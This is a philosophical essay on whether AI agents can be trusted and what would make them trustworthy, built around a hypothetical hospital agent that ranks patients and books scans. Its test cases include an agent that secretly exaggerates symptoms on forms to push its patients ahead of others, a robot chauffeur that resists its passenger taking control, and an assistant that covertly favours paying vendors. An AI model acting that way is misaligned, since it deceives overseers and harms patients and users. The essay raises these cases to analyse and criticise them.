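Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to have, rather than what trust is. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto because they thought the new definition explained more. On this approach, Ryan has to show that people would be better off with a concept of trust that excludes machines, not just that trusting a machine sounds odd.

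Viehoff thinks the concept of trust should do four things: separate trust from reliance, explain why people trust and how this helps them cooperate, make sense of how they feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff compares accounts that restrict trust to full agents, such as people, with accounts that don't, such as Nguyen's.

Neither the restricted accounts nor Nguyen's account draws the better distinction between trust and reliance, because each is useful for a different purpose. The restricted accounts help people notice when their dependence on someone could motivate that person to do what they need, while Nguyen's helps them notice when they have stopped checking. A doctor, for example, has good reason to want to know both.

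The restricted accounts seem to have a stronger argument from feelings, because only an agent can betray anybody. Viehoff replies that much ordinary trust doesn't involve betrayal. A lecturer whose student misses an online meeting is slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff concludes that failures of trust all involve surprise, the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation.

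Viehoff's broader concept seems too thin. It can include machines partly because it leaves out what the trustor was entitled to expect. A freak snowstorm in May also reverses a reasonable expectation, but nobody thinks the weather has let them down in Baier's sense. Nor can the violinist expect an apology from the bow, as the lecturer can from the student.

On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they set their clocks by him without thinking about it, whereas Baier used the example to show that they relied on him without trusting him. Viehoff grants that accounts like Nguyen's have difficulty with such distinctions between people, and doesn't claim that the broader concept of trust is the right one. The restricted accounts have a similar difficulty with machines, because under them the doctor has no word for the difference between using the agent warily and building her whole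 day around it.

### Trust as no longer checking

Nguyen's attitude applies to the hospital agent without much adjustment. Zanotti and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò about medical AI. At first a doctor only relies on the system, and she keeps revising her opinion of it as she uses it and talks to colleagues. Once she stops revising her opinion and simply relies on the system, she trusts it. If she also believes that this is appropriate, the three call her trust "reflective".

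If this is trust, people can trust AI, and many do. But accepting the proposal means conceding almost everything Ryan cares about. The agent needs no goodwill and owes the doctor nothing. The agent also doesn't change when she stops checking, and she might stop because she has seen enough evidence or because she is tired. The proposal doesn't explain how a machine could deserve trust in any way beyond working well.

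### Two notions of trust

Zanotti and colleagues want a concept that does more than this. They start from what people need the phrase "trustworthy AI" for. In the European guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack fall under just one of the seven requirements, so they infer that the phrase is meant to cover what performance scores leave out. They propose keeping two notions of trust, both of which require reliability. Trust in people also depends on things like motives and obligations, while trust in AI also depends on ethical features of the system and its use, such as transparency, fairness and respect for human autonomy.

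They call both notions "trust" because they see a common core. In each case reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and the trustor is vulnerable and wants some assurance beyond a track record. Their example is a person climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie could get distracted or let go on purpose, but is morally obliged to keep holding it, which gives the climber a kind of guarantee, though not a certain one. They think values and ethical constraints in the design of an AI system can play a similar part. They don't extend this to lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act with more autonomy, often opaquely, and in high-stakes settings.

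This reply accepts that current AI systems have no motives, will or moral obligations, and it avoids the category mistake by denying that trust in AI needs them. But a built-in constraint gives a weaker guarantee than a person's obligation does. Jessie can recognise and act on an obligation even in a situation neither of them expected. A constraint that engineers put into the hospital agent is a reason to expect certain behaviour, and the doctor needs evidence that it works, just as she needs evidence that the scans are accurate. Ryan could reasonably say that an agent that dependably treats patients fairly is merely reliable at one more task.

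Defining "trustworthy AI" by a list of requirements also doesn't answer Simion and Kelp's complaint about unexplained lists. Zanotti and colleagues say they haven't given a full set of conditions, so someone could still answer the complaint, but only with a further account.

### What people say

People often talk about trusting machines. Viehoff gives the examples of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route and not trusting a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly. Viehoff also cites studies by Malle and Ullman in which a large majority of participants seemed untroubled when asked to assess how trustworthy AI agents are.

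"I trust the AI" sounds ordinary, but "I trust the moon" sounds peculiar, even though sailors rely on the moon for the tides. If "trust" were only a loose word for "expect", both sentences should sound fine. The difference may be that an AI system does something on a person's behalf and the moon doesn't. That would count a little against the view that people who talk of trusting AI just mean they can predict it.

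This evidence doesn't settle the matter, though, because such speech has other plausible explanations. A lecturer who says her laptop loves to crash while she teaches doesn't mean that it feels love, and "I trust the AI" could be a figure of speech too. Zanotti and colleagues note that people also use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably, so they may say they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist. The word "trust" therefore doesn't show which attitude a speaker has. Some speakers may also credit the machine with a mind it doesn't have. In the studies, people who agree to rate an AI agent's trustworthiness can make sense of the question, but they might take it to be about reliability.

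### What artificial agents do

The other way to resist the argument is to deny that artificial agents lack everything that trust requires. Fabio Fossa argues that they do lack it. According to Donati, his reason is that people can set their own goals, while designers always fix a machine's goals. On this view, a machine can't choose between competing objectives and betray someone, and when it fails it has only performed badly.

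Ryan discusses an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot driving him and his wife, who needs to get to hospital fast. Tavani tells the robot to go through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect its passengers, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani would feel let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no choice. Ryan treats this as a clear case of misplaced trust. But trust can fail without betrayal, as Baier allows with the phrase "let down", so Ryan still needs to show that feeling let down by the robot is inappropriate.

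The case is harder when the agent is built on a current language model. Such an agent can tell the doctor that it will book a scan by noon, and then do it. It can weigh one patient's claim on the scanner against another's, and refuse an instruction that would put a patient at risk. If the doctor tells it that she will be in theatre all morning and is depending on its list, it can check doubtful cases more carefully. Jones's later account requires responsiveness to someone's reliance. If that only means acting in the right way when told of the reliance, the agent seems capable of it.

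Ryan anticipated this sort of argument. He says a system may act as we do without being moved by anything, and that its apparent concern is a programmed response. The disagreement is therefore about whether responding to a reason requires feeling. O'Neill's example of the professional doctor suggests that warmth towards the trustor isn't necessary. But the doctor presumably cares about something, such as doing her job properly, and Ryan would deny that the agent cares even about that.

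Even if behaviour is enough to make an agent responsive, it isn't enough to make it open to blame. A nurse who apologises for a missed scan may feel guilty and may lose his job, but an agent can produce the same apology without either consequence. Someone who argues from behaviour should therefore concede that agents don't meet the conditions of an obligation account such as Ryan's, at least for now. They should also concede that a few good responses are weak evidence, because the agent may take account of the doctor's reliance when she mentions it and ignore it when she doesn't.

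### Between people and shelves

Donati thinks that trust can be relevant to artificial agents even if they don't qualify as moral agents. She thinks trust comes in degrees and that these systems probably belong somewhere between people and inanimate objects. When a shelf collapses, its owner loses a vase, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car leaves a moral decision to the car if it has to swerve towards one pedestrian or another. Donati thinks that neither "reliance" nor accounts of trust broad enough to cover every working device capture this difference.

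The size of the harm can't explain the difference, since a bridge can kill more people than a car. In reply to a similar objection about landmines, Donati says that an autonomous weapon assesses a situation and makes a decision, while a landmine doesn't, and that people are uncertain what the weapon will do. Her reply gives a better basis for an intermediate attitude than the stakes do, and it fits Baier's point that trusting someone involves giving them discretion. Unlike a shelf, the agent is given discretion when the hospital lets it decide who gets the last scanner slot, a choice that a nurse used to make.

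Donati allows that it may be a mistake to treat autonomous systems as moral agents, and she leaves the intermediate attitude undefined. A doctor who accepts her view knows to expect more of the agent than of a shelf and less than of a colleague, but still has to work out what that includes. The doctor can also agree with Donati that the agent makes morally serious decisions without thinking that it can answer for them.

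### Whether the word "trust" blurs responsibility

Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, humanises machines, and diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use them. These worries are about the effects of talking this way, so they could all be justified even if the doctor can, strictly speaking, trust the agent. They still matter a great deal on Viehoff's approach, because the effects of using a concept are part of what makes it good or bad.

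The first worry seems the least serious. People have long talked about trusting ropes and ladders, and this doesn't seem to have made them value their friends less. The worry about responsibility is more pressing. Viehoff quotes Pepijn Al, who argues that talking about trusting AI can give the false impression that when a system fails, the company shares responsibility with it or has none. Bryson would say that companies have no excuse for this, because software developers can keep records of who did what, just as carmakers do.

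Viehoff explains the danger with Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are using and the one they actually apply. School staff, for instance, might define "parent" as a biological parent but in practice use the word for whoever looks after the child. Similarly, people might agree that an AI system has no goodwill or responsibility, call it trustworthy anyway, and then treat it as if it had both.

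The evidence is mixed on whether talk of trusting AI agents leads people to hold those agents morally responsible. Viehoff cites Malle and Ullman's finding that people who think trustworthiness applies to AI agents are no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible, which counts against the worry. But Viehoff also cites experiments by Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart in which younger adults were more likely than older ones to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous. In another study, by Krügel and colleagues, laypeople seemed more likely to trust an untrustworthy AI agent than an untrustworthy human one. These last two findings suggest that some people are open to confusion about AI agents, though they don't show that the word "trust" causes it.

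Viehoff's main reply is that if people stop using the word "trust" for machines, they must also give up "distrust". They could then only decline to rely on a machine, and a patient whose hospital uses the agent may not have that choice. Viehoff thinks people facing powerful companies and obscure technology need a way to express suspicion and anger. Telling a company that the public distrusts its system may also push it to meet a higher standard, an effect Viehoff compares to therapeutic trust.

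This is an argument for distrusting somebody, but it isn't clear that it has to be the machine. Patients could direct the same anger at the hospital or the vendor, who can do something about it. Viehoff admits that whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is partly an empirical question, and that the effects are hard to predict. Viehoff also concedes that if everyone adopted a concept with no normative expectations in it, saying "we distrust your system" would lose some of its force, because a company would take it to mean "we keep checking it". This gives Viehoff some reason to prefer a moderate account, such as Nickel's later one, on which people can expect a machine to serve its purpose while directing any blame at its designer.

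Calling AI "reliable" rather than "trustworthy" may be no better at keeping people responsible. Zanotti and colleagues consider a proposal to drop "trustworthy" and build ethical requirements into "reliable" instead. They fear that this would turn moral questions into design problems for engineers, and so remove responsibility from everybody else. A hospital can write "AI error" on an incident form whichever word it uses. It seems to matter more whether the form also has a space for the name of the person who has to answer for the error.

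### Trusting the makers

If people can't trust the agent, they may still trust the people behind it. Freiman traces this view to several writers. On Gloria Origgi's account, a person who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Ryan says the same about eBay, where buyers rely on the website and its algorithms to work but trust the company to protect them from fraud. The European group had applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology, to the people and organisations behind it, and to the wider system they form together. Ryan objected to applying it to the technology, but not to trusting organisations.

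This view puts blame where it can have some effect. If the hospital agent overlooks a group of patients, the vendor can retrain it, the hospital can switch it off, and a regulator can order either of them to act. All three can make commitments and lose something by breaking them. The view also explains why people are often angry with a company when its product fails. Viehoff makes a related point against the idea that we can trust a device but be betrayed by its designer. If a phone's owner feels betrayed by the engineer who designed it, the owner probably trusted the engineer rather than the phone.

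The public doesn't seem to have much trust in the people who make AI. Few US adults are confident that technology company leaders will act in the public's best interests, according to Pew Research Center data reported in *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026). In August 2026, a CNBC poll with Generational Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 about nine technology leaders, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Most did not trust these leaders to "act responsibly" on AI, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (Сизов, 2026). In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026)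 reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants.

Whether people trust AI itself any more than this is harder to say. According to the headline of Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), the makers are "even less trusted". Staunstrup (2026), in *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*, reports a widely cited Pew finding that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing role of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But that question measures concern, and a patient could trust the hospital agent with her scan and still worry about what AI will do to her job. The Pew and CNBC results also can't show whether people trust AI or its makers less, because the surveys put different questions to different age groups.

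The wording of the questions about makers matters too. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans for an overall judgement of the leaders of AI companies. Two months earlier, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) had asked about companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. Someone who thought honest people ran a company could reasonably answer "none" to the question about control.

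### The honest developer

A developer can deserve trust and still not know what its agent will do. Suppose the hospital's vendor tests the agent on every kind of case it can think of and publishes all the results, including the bad ones. One night, two urgent patients need the same scanner while a third patient's scan arrives damaged, and the agent cancels a booking that nobody at the vendor expected it to touch. The patient with that booking misses the scan, even though the vendor was honest and careful and the doctor had good reason to trust it.

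Ryan discusses a related argument by Andreas Matthias that it would be unfair to hold designers responsible for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what such machines do. Ryan replies that companies have always had to answer for their products and that greater autonomy doesn't excuse them. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer is still responsible. He seems right about responsibility, but knowing who will answer for a mistake doesn't tell the doctor how likely the mistake is. Zanotti and colleagues note that with deep learning, the technique behind many medical systems, it is often virtually impossible to reconstruct how a system reached its output. So even a completely open vendor may have little to tell her about an unusual case.

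The gap exists because the makers and the agent have different tasks. The doctor can trust the vendor to test the agent and report faults, the hospital to install it sensibly, and the regulator to check on both, but none of them ranks this morning's patients. Each could do its own job well while the agent ranks badly. Conversely, a company that lies to its investors may sell an excellent scan reader. Metzinger assumed this was possible when he worried about unethical companies with robust AI.

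Rieder, Simon and Wong try to narrow the gap by setting more conditions for the whole system. In Freiman's summary, they think trust in an AI system makes sense only if the system includes human agents, is reliable, monitors its own limits, takes account of the interests of those who trust it, and discloses how it works and who profits from it. They doubt that a product label could ensure all this, and they would ultimately trust only the democratic and political culture around the product. That may be good advice for a patient, who can't assess the vendor and has to hope that somebody else has. It helps the doctor less with her list, because a healthy political culture is even less directly connected to the scanner than the vendor is.

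For the kinds of cases the agent has often handled, she probably only needs to know how reliable it is, as Ryan recommends. But there may be no record to consult for the night with the damaged scan, and the hospital has given the agent discretion partly so that it can handle such cases.

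## Accounts of trustworthiness that could fit a machine

On a night unlike anything in the agent's record, the doctor needs some idea of what would make the agent deserve her trust. Several philosophers and AI researchers have tried to explain this without requiring the agent to feel anything or to wish her well. Their accounts differ on four cases.

Two of the cases come from Simion and Kelp. In one, a system that reads scans works exactly as its designers intended, but they gave it no way to recognise simple, common tumours. In the other, a self-driving car's owner tells it to go to City Hall, but the car takes on no commitment to get there or to do anything else.

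The other two cases are a plain thermometer that shows the right temperature and a version of the hospital agent that gets urgent patients scanned sooner than any nurse could. The agent does this by exaggerating their symptoms on the forms it sends to the scanning department, which pushes other patients back. The doctor doesn't know about this and would stop it if she did.

Most people would probably say that the scan reader, the car and the exaggerating agent don't deserve trust, and that the thermometer is reliable but not trustworthy. Anyone proposing an account can reject one of these judgements, but should have a good reason.

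### Reliable competence

On Jones's later view, a trustworthy person is competent and treats other people's reliance as a reason to act. The least demanding account drops the second condition and defines A as trustworthy for B if A is reliably competent. For a machine, this means that it stays accurate across all the conditions in which B will use it.

An agent that performs well under ordinary conditions may not be reliable when those conditions change. Suppose a hospital has two old scanners and a new one. Agent A ranks 90% of patients correctly whichever scanner took the image. Agent B ranks 99% correctly with the old scanners but only 60% with the new one. B is better on most days, but a doctor whose patients all go through the new scanner shouldn't trust B.

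The argument for the revision is that Jones required responsiveness only because people can be good at something and choose not to do it. A nurse who reads scans well, for example, might not bother to read one on a Friday afternoon. If machines can't make that choice, only human trustees need to be responsive, and requiring it of every trustee excludes machines for no good reason.

But the nurse who doesn't bother on Fridays isn't reliably competent either. If a machine can be trustworthy by being reliable, without being responsive, it seems that a person can too. The account then becomes Gambetta's, on which a trustworthy person is just someone who is likely enough to do what we rely on them to do.

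Artificial agents can probably also do less than they are able to. An agent that chooses its own actions might skip the hardest scans to finish the list sooner, even though it could read them. Braun and Albrecht, in *The Necessity and Possibility of Trustworthy AI*, argue that relying on AI is risky in the same way as relying on people. They call AI agents "pseudo-agents" because such agents have states that cause actions, as beliefs and desires do, but no perspective from which to justify those actions. In their account, a trustworthy AI agent must be reliable and competent, and must also have a kind of motivation that somebody can explain in normative terms. The developers can give this explanation if the system can't.

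The scan reader and the car fail the test of reliable competence, since neither does what its user needs. The thermometer passes, and so does the exaggerating agent if its task is just to get urgent patients scanned quickly. A defender of the account could answer that filling in forms honestly is part of the task, just as a competent accountant doesn't forge receipts. That seems right, but then nobody can apply the test without first working out what the task includes.

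### Commitments by design

In Hawley's 2019 book, trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments, so they are careful about what they take on and diligent about doing it. Their motives don't matter, so the account seems suitable for machines. Machines don't literally commit themselves to anything, but Simion and Kelp consider the suggestion that machines incur commitments through their design. A cancer-detecting system would be "committed" to finding tumours because its designers meant it to find them.

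Simion and Kelp object that the blind scan reader does everything its designers intended, so it would be as trustworthy as a reader that can recognise common tumours. They also imagine a reader designed to crash whenever a common tumour appears. When it crashed, it would be keeping its commitments.

Hawley replies that, for people, entering a role can commit someone to taking on further commitments. A new nurse is committed to following the hospital's emergency procedures, even if he never promised to. Similarly, a cancer-detecting system might be committed to recognising common tumours just because it is that kind of system. Simion and Kelp answer that if a machine's commitments come from its design, this one would have to come from a design plan for cancer-detecting systems in general, and no such plan exists because only particular products have design plans.

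People can also satisfy Hawley's definition by taking on hardly any commitments, so a car with none would count as perfectly trustworthy. Simion and Kelp think such a car would be less trustworthy than one that accepts instructions and sometimes fails to carry them out.

A defender of Hawley could argue that the commitments come from somewhere other than the design. The vendor sold the reader as a cancer detector, which arguably committed it to supplying a product that can find common tumours. This explains why the hospital could complain, but because the commitment is the vendor's, it gives the hospital a reason to distrust the vendor rather than the reader.

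### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that a machine's obligations come from its function. An AI system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task. The closer its disposition comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is.

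In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) explain how a machine could have obligations by comparing machines to the human heart. The heart's function is to pump blood, so there are norms for how it should work, such as how fast it should beat. A heart that malfunctions violates these norms, even though it has no will.

Machines can get their functions in two ways. A design function comes from the designers' intentions, and a machine can have one without ever performing it, as failed inventions do. An etiological function comes from a history of success. Earlier things of the same type did something that benefited people, and this helps explain why things of that type still exist. Knives have the function of cutting in both senses, because their designers intend them to cut and people still have knives because earlier ones cut things.

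When the two sorts of function lead to conflicting norms, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norms override the design norms. Cancer-detecting systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so on this view the blind scan reader ought to recognise them too, whatever its designers intended.

The same reasoning should apply to the car, since taking people where they want to go is presumably why self-driving cars exist. The car's maker might compare it to Kelp and Simion's example of a satnav that nobody ever switches on, which violates no obligation because it only has to guide people when it is functioning. But the car has received an instruction and still does nothing. Kelp and Simion also require a disposition to function normally, which the car lacks.

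They give etiological norms priority because what matters most in a thing with a function is that it reliably fulfils that function. They add that designers tend to copy whatever works into the next generation of products. This may be true, but how designers will build later readers doesn't show which norm applies to the present one.

The rule also depends on the system having a history. The first cancer-detecting system had only a design function. If its designers had made it unable to detect common tumours, it would still have met all its obligations. Simion and Kelp objected to the extension of Hawley's account because it had this same result. An agent that books tests on its own may be new enough to have the same problem.

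So far this covers trustworthiness for one task. Simion and Kelp think that when people call something trustworthy without qualification, the context sets a threshold by determining which tasks count (breadth) and how strong the disposition has to be for each (depth). In "a trustworthy physician", for example, the noun limits the tasks to things like diagnosing and prescribing.

Suppose that in normal conditions the hospital agent does what it should 99% of the time when spotting collapsed lungs, 97% when booking tests, and 80% when choosing between two urgent patients. A radiologist who needs it only to spot collapsed lungs, and requires 98%, can truthfully call it trustworthy. A night-shift doctor who needs it to do all three, and requires 95% for each, can truthfully say it is not. The percentages are only a rough guide to the agent's disposition, since a poor agent may do well for a month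 by luck.

The account can explain why a requirement matters in one setting and not in another, which a bare list can't do. A requirement applies to a system if meeting it helps the system fulfill its obligations. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system probably has an obligation to be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may owe patients much less explanation, since they often couldn't understand it.

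The thermometer counts as trustworthy on this account, because people keep thermometers to show the temperature and this one does. The account does exclude some kinds of reliability. A round thermometer may reliably roll off the table, but it isn't trustworthy for that, because rolling isn't its function. Still, anything that reliably performs its function counts as trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion seem to accept this. They point out that people ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained new car and distrust a neighbour's battered old one. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) reply in effect that such talk is figurative, since demanding an apology from a car would be inappropriate.

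Kelp and Simion suggest that machines can betray people. If trusting someone involves believing that they ought to do something, and not just predicting that they will, then norms that come from a thing's function can supply the "ought". But by this reasoning a patient's own heart could betray him by stopping. A heart ought to beat in a different sense from the one in which a nurse ought to check on a patient, and only the nurse's failure makes resentment appropriate.

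In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi doubts that functions create obligations. Choi imagines a woman whom a bioengineer creates to navigate vehicles all her life, and whose survival depends on her skill at it. She still has no obligation to navigate. Kelp and Simion answer that functional norms only require a thing to do its job when it is working normally in normal conditions. This clarifies what the norms require, but it doesn't explain why a satnav has an obligation that the woman lacks. It may be best to read "obligation" here as a technical term for what a machine is supposed to do.

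### The recommender and the gang member

J. Adam Carter's objection concerns systems that do something other than diagnosis. Finding tumours is a representational function, meaning that a system succeeds at it by representing the world accurately. As Kelp and Simion report it, the objection leaves them with two unattractive options.

If only representational functions create the relevant obligations, then AlphaCode, a system that writes computer code, couldn't be trustworthy however good its code was, and neither could many other AI systems. The hospital agent could be trustworthy at reading scans but not at booking them. If all functions create such obligations, then YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching, would be maximally trustworthy when it did so perfectly, even while spreading conspiracy theories. Rune Nyrup also raised this second worry.

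Kelp and Simion agree that it would be wrong to count only representational functions, so they accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, though not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly carries out a killing when the boss orders one. In their view, moral norms apply to how people use the recommender and may be a reason to modify it or give it up, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

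The comparison works for the boss, who does the trusting. A viewer who trusts the recommender presumably trusts it to find something worth watching, not to keep her watching late into the night. Simion and Kelp could allow for this by asking who received the past benefits that etiological functions depend on. Otherwise, a system may count as trustworthy on their account because it serves a company's purposes, which is little use to a viewer deciding whether to trust it.

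The exaggerating agent is also a difficult case for Simion and Kelp. They say a trustworthy system does its job in the way that people designed or selected it to. The hospital wanted honest forms, so the agent violates its design norms. But on their account, etiological norms, which come from what a system is selected for, override design norms. If hospitals keep the agents that get urgent patients scanned fastest, and exaggerating symptoms works, then exaggeration could become the proper way for such agents to function. Simion and Kelp might reply that exaggerating would stop working once the scanning department noticed. Perhaps it would, but the agent shouldn't count as trustworthy in the meantime.

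### What a general-purpose agent is for

Many current agents run on a general-purpose language model, which might draft letters for one customer and write software for another, so the function of such an agent isn't obvious.

Its function could be very broad, such as doing what users ask. But then it would be obliged to exaggerate symptoms for any doctor who asked. Alternatively, it could have many narrow functions, gained one by one as people found new uses for it. Then it would have no obligations in a task that was new to it, so on the night with the damaged scan it would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

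Choi imagines an artificial general intelligence that acquires new functions by interacting with its surroundings. He stipulates that these are neither design functions nor etiological ones, so on Simion and Kelp's account they create no obligations, no matter how many people come to depend on them.

A better option is to look at how somebody has deployed the agent. By setting it up to rank patients and book tests, the hospital acts as a designer and gives it a design function. This function covers unusual nights, because the hospital wants the agent to manage the list then too. But it doesn't settle what the agent should do when two urgent patients need the same scanner, and there may be no history of success to go by, so somebody has to say what a good decision would be.

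Choi argues that trustworthiness also includes a disposition to do good things that aren't obligatory. Suppose an agent's only job is to rank chest scans for signs of lung disease, but it detects a broken rib and alerts the doctor. Kelp and Simion reply that two of the three main philosophical views about such acts imply some obligation to do them. Where there is no obligation, they doubt that doing such things makes an agent more trustworthy. For example, a nursery that gives children a sticker every Friday is no more trustworthy than an equally good one that doesn't.

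Doing more than the job requires can also make an agent less trustworthy. The doctor would welcome an alert about the rib, but an agent that booked an operation would overstep its discretion, like Baier's babysitter who painted the nursery purple.

### Responding to moral facts

Purves and colleagues build moral considerations directly into their account. They see an AI system as part of a larger institution, and hold that a trustworthy one is competent at its assigned task, responds to the morally salient facts that govern the context in which people use it, and publicly provides evidence of both. They base this on Purves and Davis's model of institutional trust and on Margaret Urban Walker's account of default trust, the kind that people place in strangers and services without thinking about it.

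Such a system responds to facts about the situation, like how long a patient has been in pain, whereas Jones's trustee responds to someone's reliance. The hospital could test for this by changing one such fact in an otherwise identical case and checking whether the ranking changes, and the system could pass without caring about the patient.

The blind scan reader isn't competent, and the thermometer responds only to heat. The exaggerating agent does its assigned task very well but still fails, because the needs of the patients it pushes back don't affect what it writes on the forms.

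Purves and colleagues apply their account only to systems that inform decisions about "qualification problems", in which someone must decide whether an individual qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. They argue that, on reasonable assumptions about trust, no other AI systems can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. They also want to exclude mere tools without requiring full moral agency, and the restriction seems to help. A bank's loan decision, for example, ought to respect certain facts about the applicant. A system that advises the bank can therefore make moral mistakes, whereas a spell-checker's mistakes are mostly not moral ones.

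Tools are excluded because they can't respond to moral facts, not because of the restriction. During an epidemic, for example, a clinic may take people's temperature at the door to decide who can come in. Its thermometer then informs a decision about who qualifies for entry, but it still isn't trustworthy.

The restriction is also too narrow for agents that act. The account applies when the hospital agent ranks patients, because the ranking helps decide who qualifies for an early scan. But the agent can also treat people badly by exaggerating on a form or cancelling a booking, and neither is a judgement about who qualifies for something. A self-driving car that passes too close to a cyclist isn't judging whether the cyclist qualifies for anything either. The account wouldn't apply to the car, whether the car undertook nothing or drove perfectly.

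Purves and colleagues could broaden "treatment" to cover everything an agent does to people, but then the restriction would exclude very little. It seems better to drop the restriction and keep the requirement of responsiveness, which suits both actions and judgements.

Purves and colleagues' requirement of public evidence is more debatable. Kelp and Simion point out that someone can be fully trustworthy even while a joker spreads misleading evidence that they are not. This suggests that evidence affects whether people are justified in trusting someone, not whether that person deserves trust. That seems right about individuals, but being open about their work is part of the job of public institutions, and a hospital that hid its agent's error rate would be less trustworthy for hiding it. Purves and colleagues have an institutional model in mind, so their requirement makes more sense for the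 hospital and its agent together than for the agent alone.

### Competence and alignment

People disagree about which facts are morally salient. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this problem by starting from the user. Such assistants plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, and the researchers work at Google, which makes them. On their account, an assistant is trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users' values and interests. For this to be possible, its developers need the competence to make it capable, and the competence, motives and commitments to make it aligned.

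Manzini and colleagues argue that users need evidence from an assistant's design, its developer's practices and outside oversight for their trust in the assistant to be justified.

Manzini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. It may still be excellent at booking holidays. If such assistants exist to earn commissions, Simion and Kelp may find it hard to say what is wrong with this one, whereas on Manzini and colleagues' account it clearly isn't trustworthy. The exaggerating agent fails for the same reason, since the doctor would reject its methods.

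An assistant can also be misaligned by accident. In another of their examples, developers train a medical assistant on posts from an online forum where non-experts discuss illness, and it gives compelling but unsafe advice.

The car that undertakes nothing may have all the capabilities it needs, but doing nothing doesn't serve its owner's interests. Whether the blind scan reader fails depends on what it is "supposed to do". If that means what its designers planned, the scan reader passes, so the account needs something like Simion and Kelp's etiological functions to fail it. The thermometer does what it is supposed to and doesn't conflict with anyone's values.

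Manzini and colleagues would say that we merely rely on thermometers, rather than trust them, because they are predictable, whereas AI systems are complex, opaque and autonomous enough to leave us uncertain. But uncertainty can't explain the difference, since the weather is uncertain too. A better explanation is that alignment only matters for something that can choose between ways of doing its task, which a thermometer can't.

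The condition about developers' motives seems too strong. A company that cares only about profit might still build an aligned assistant because its customers and regulators force it to. The company's motives are evidence about the assistant, particularly about what the next update might do, but they don't make this version any less aligned.

Alignment with the user also leaves out other people's interests. Suppose the doctor would be glad for the agent to exaggerate her patients' symptoms. The agent would then be aligned with her values, but this would not help the patients it pushed back. Manzini and colleagues recognise that assistants working for different users may compete, for example over concert tickets, even when cooperation would benefit everyone.

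Fei Song proposes that people can trust a network of people and machines if the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion raise a similar problem here, that such a network could still treat some groups unjustly. Likewise, every agent in the hospital could be aligned with its own doctor while patients without a pushy doctor waited longest. Purves and colleagues' requirement that an agent respond to morally salient facts is better suited to this problem.

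### Agents that supply knowledge

The hospital agent also tells people things. It may write in a patient's record that a shadow on the lung has grown since the spring, and other doctors or agents may act on that. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss such agents. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue goals such as gaining knowledge without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. To be trustworthy, it needs demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

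By competence they mean that the agent has to give correct answers, distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and judge how reliable its sources are, including other agents. It also has to keep its knowledge up to date. If the spring scan turns out to belong to someone else, the agent should withdraw its claim about the shadow and revise any ranking that depended on it.

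Falsifiability requires the agent to present its claims so that other people can prove them wrong. The agent should be able to state its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting evidence, and say when its conclusion would no longer hold.

The philosopher Nancy Potter treats trustworthiness in people as a virtue, but Simion and Kelp object that it is unclear whether AI systems can have virtues. Marchal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by holding that an agent serves the same function as a virtuous person, whatever its internal states, if it reliably behaves virtuously. Such behaviour includes not asserting falsehoods, being honest about the limits of its knowledge, and revising its beliefs to make them more accurate. An agent that admits its limits during testing but claims knowledge it lacks on a hospital ward wouldn't qualify, because its behaviour isn't reliable.

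They add that part of an agent's trustworthiness comes from the surrounding system, as it does for human experts through peer review and penalties for dishonesty. This could mean that the system improves results, as when a review catches the agent's mistakes and makes the hospital's records more accurate. It could also mean only that the system gives people another reason to trust the agent, as a certificate does when it changes nothing about the agent.

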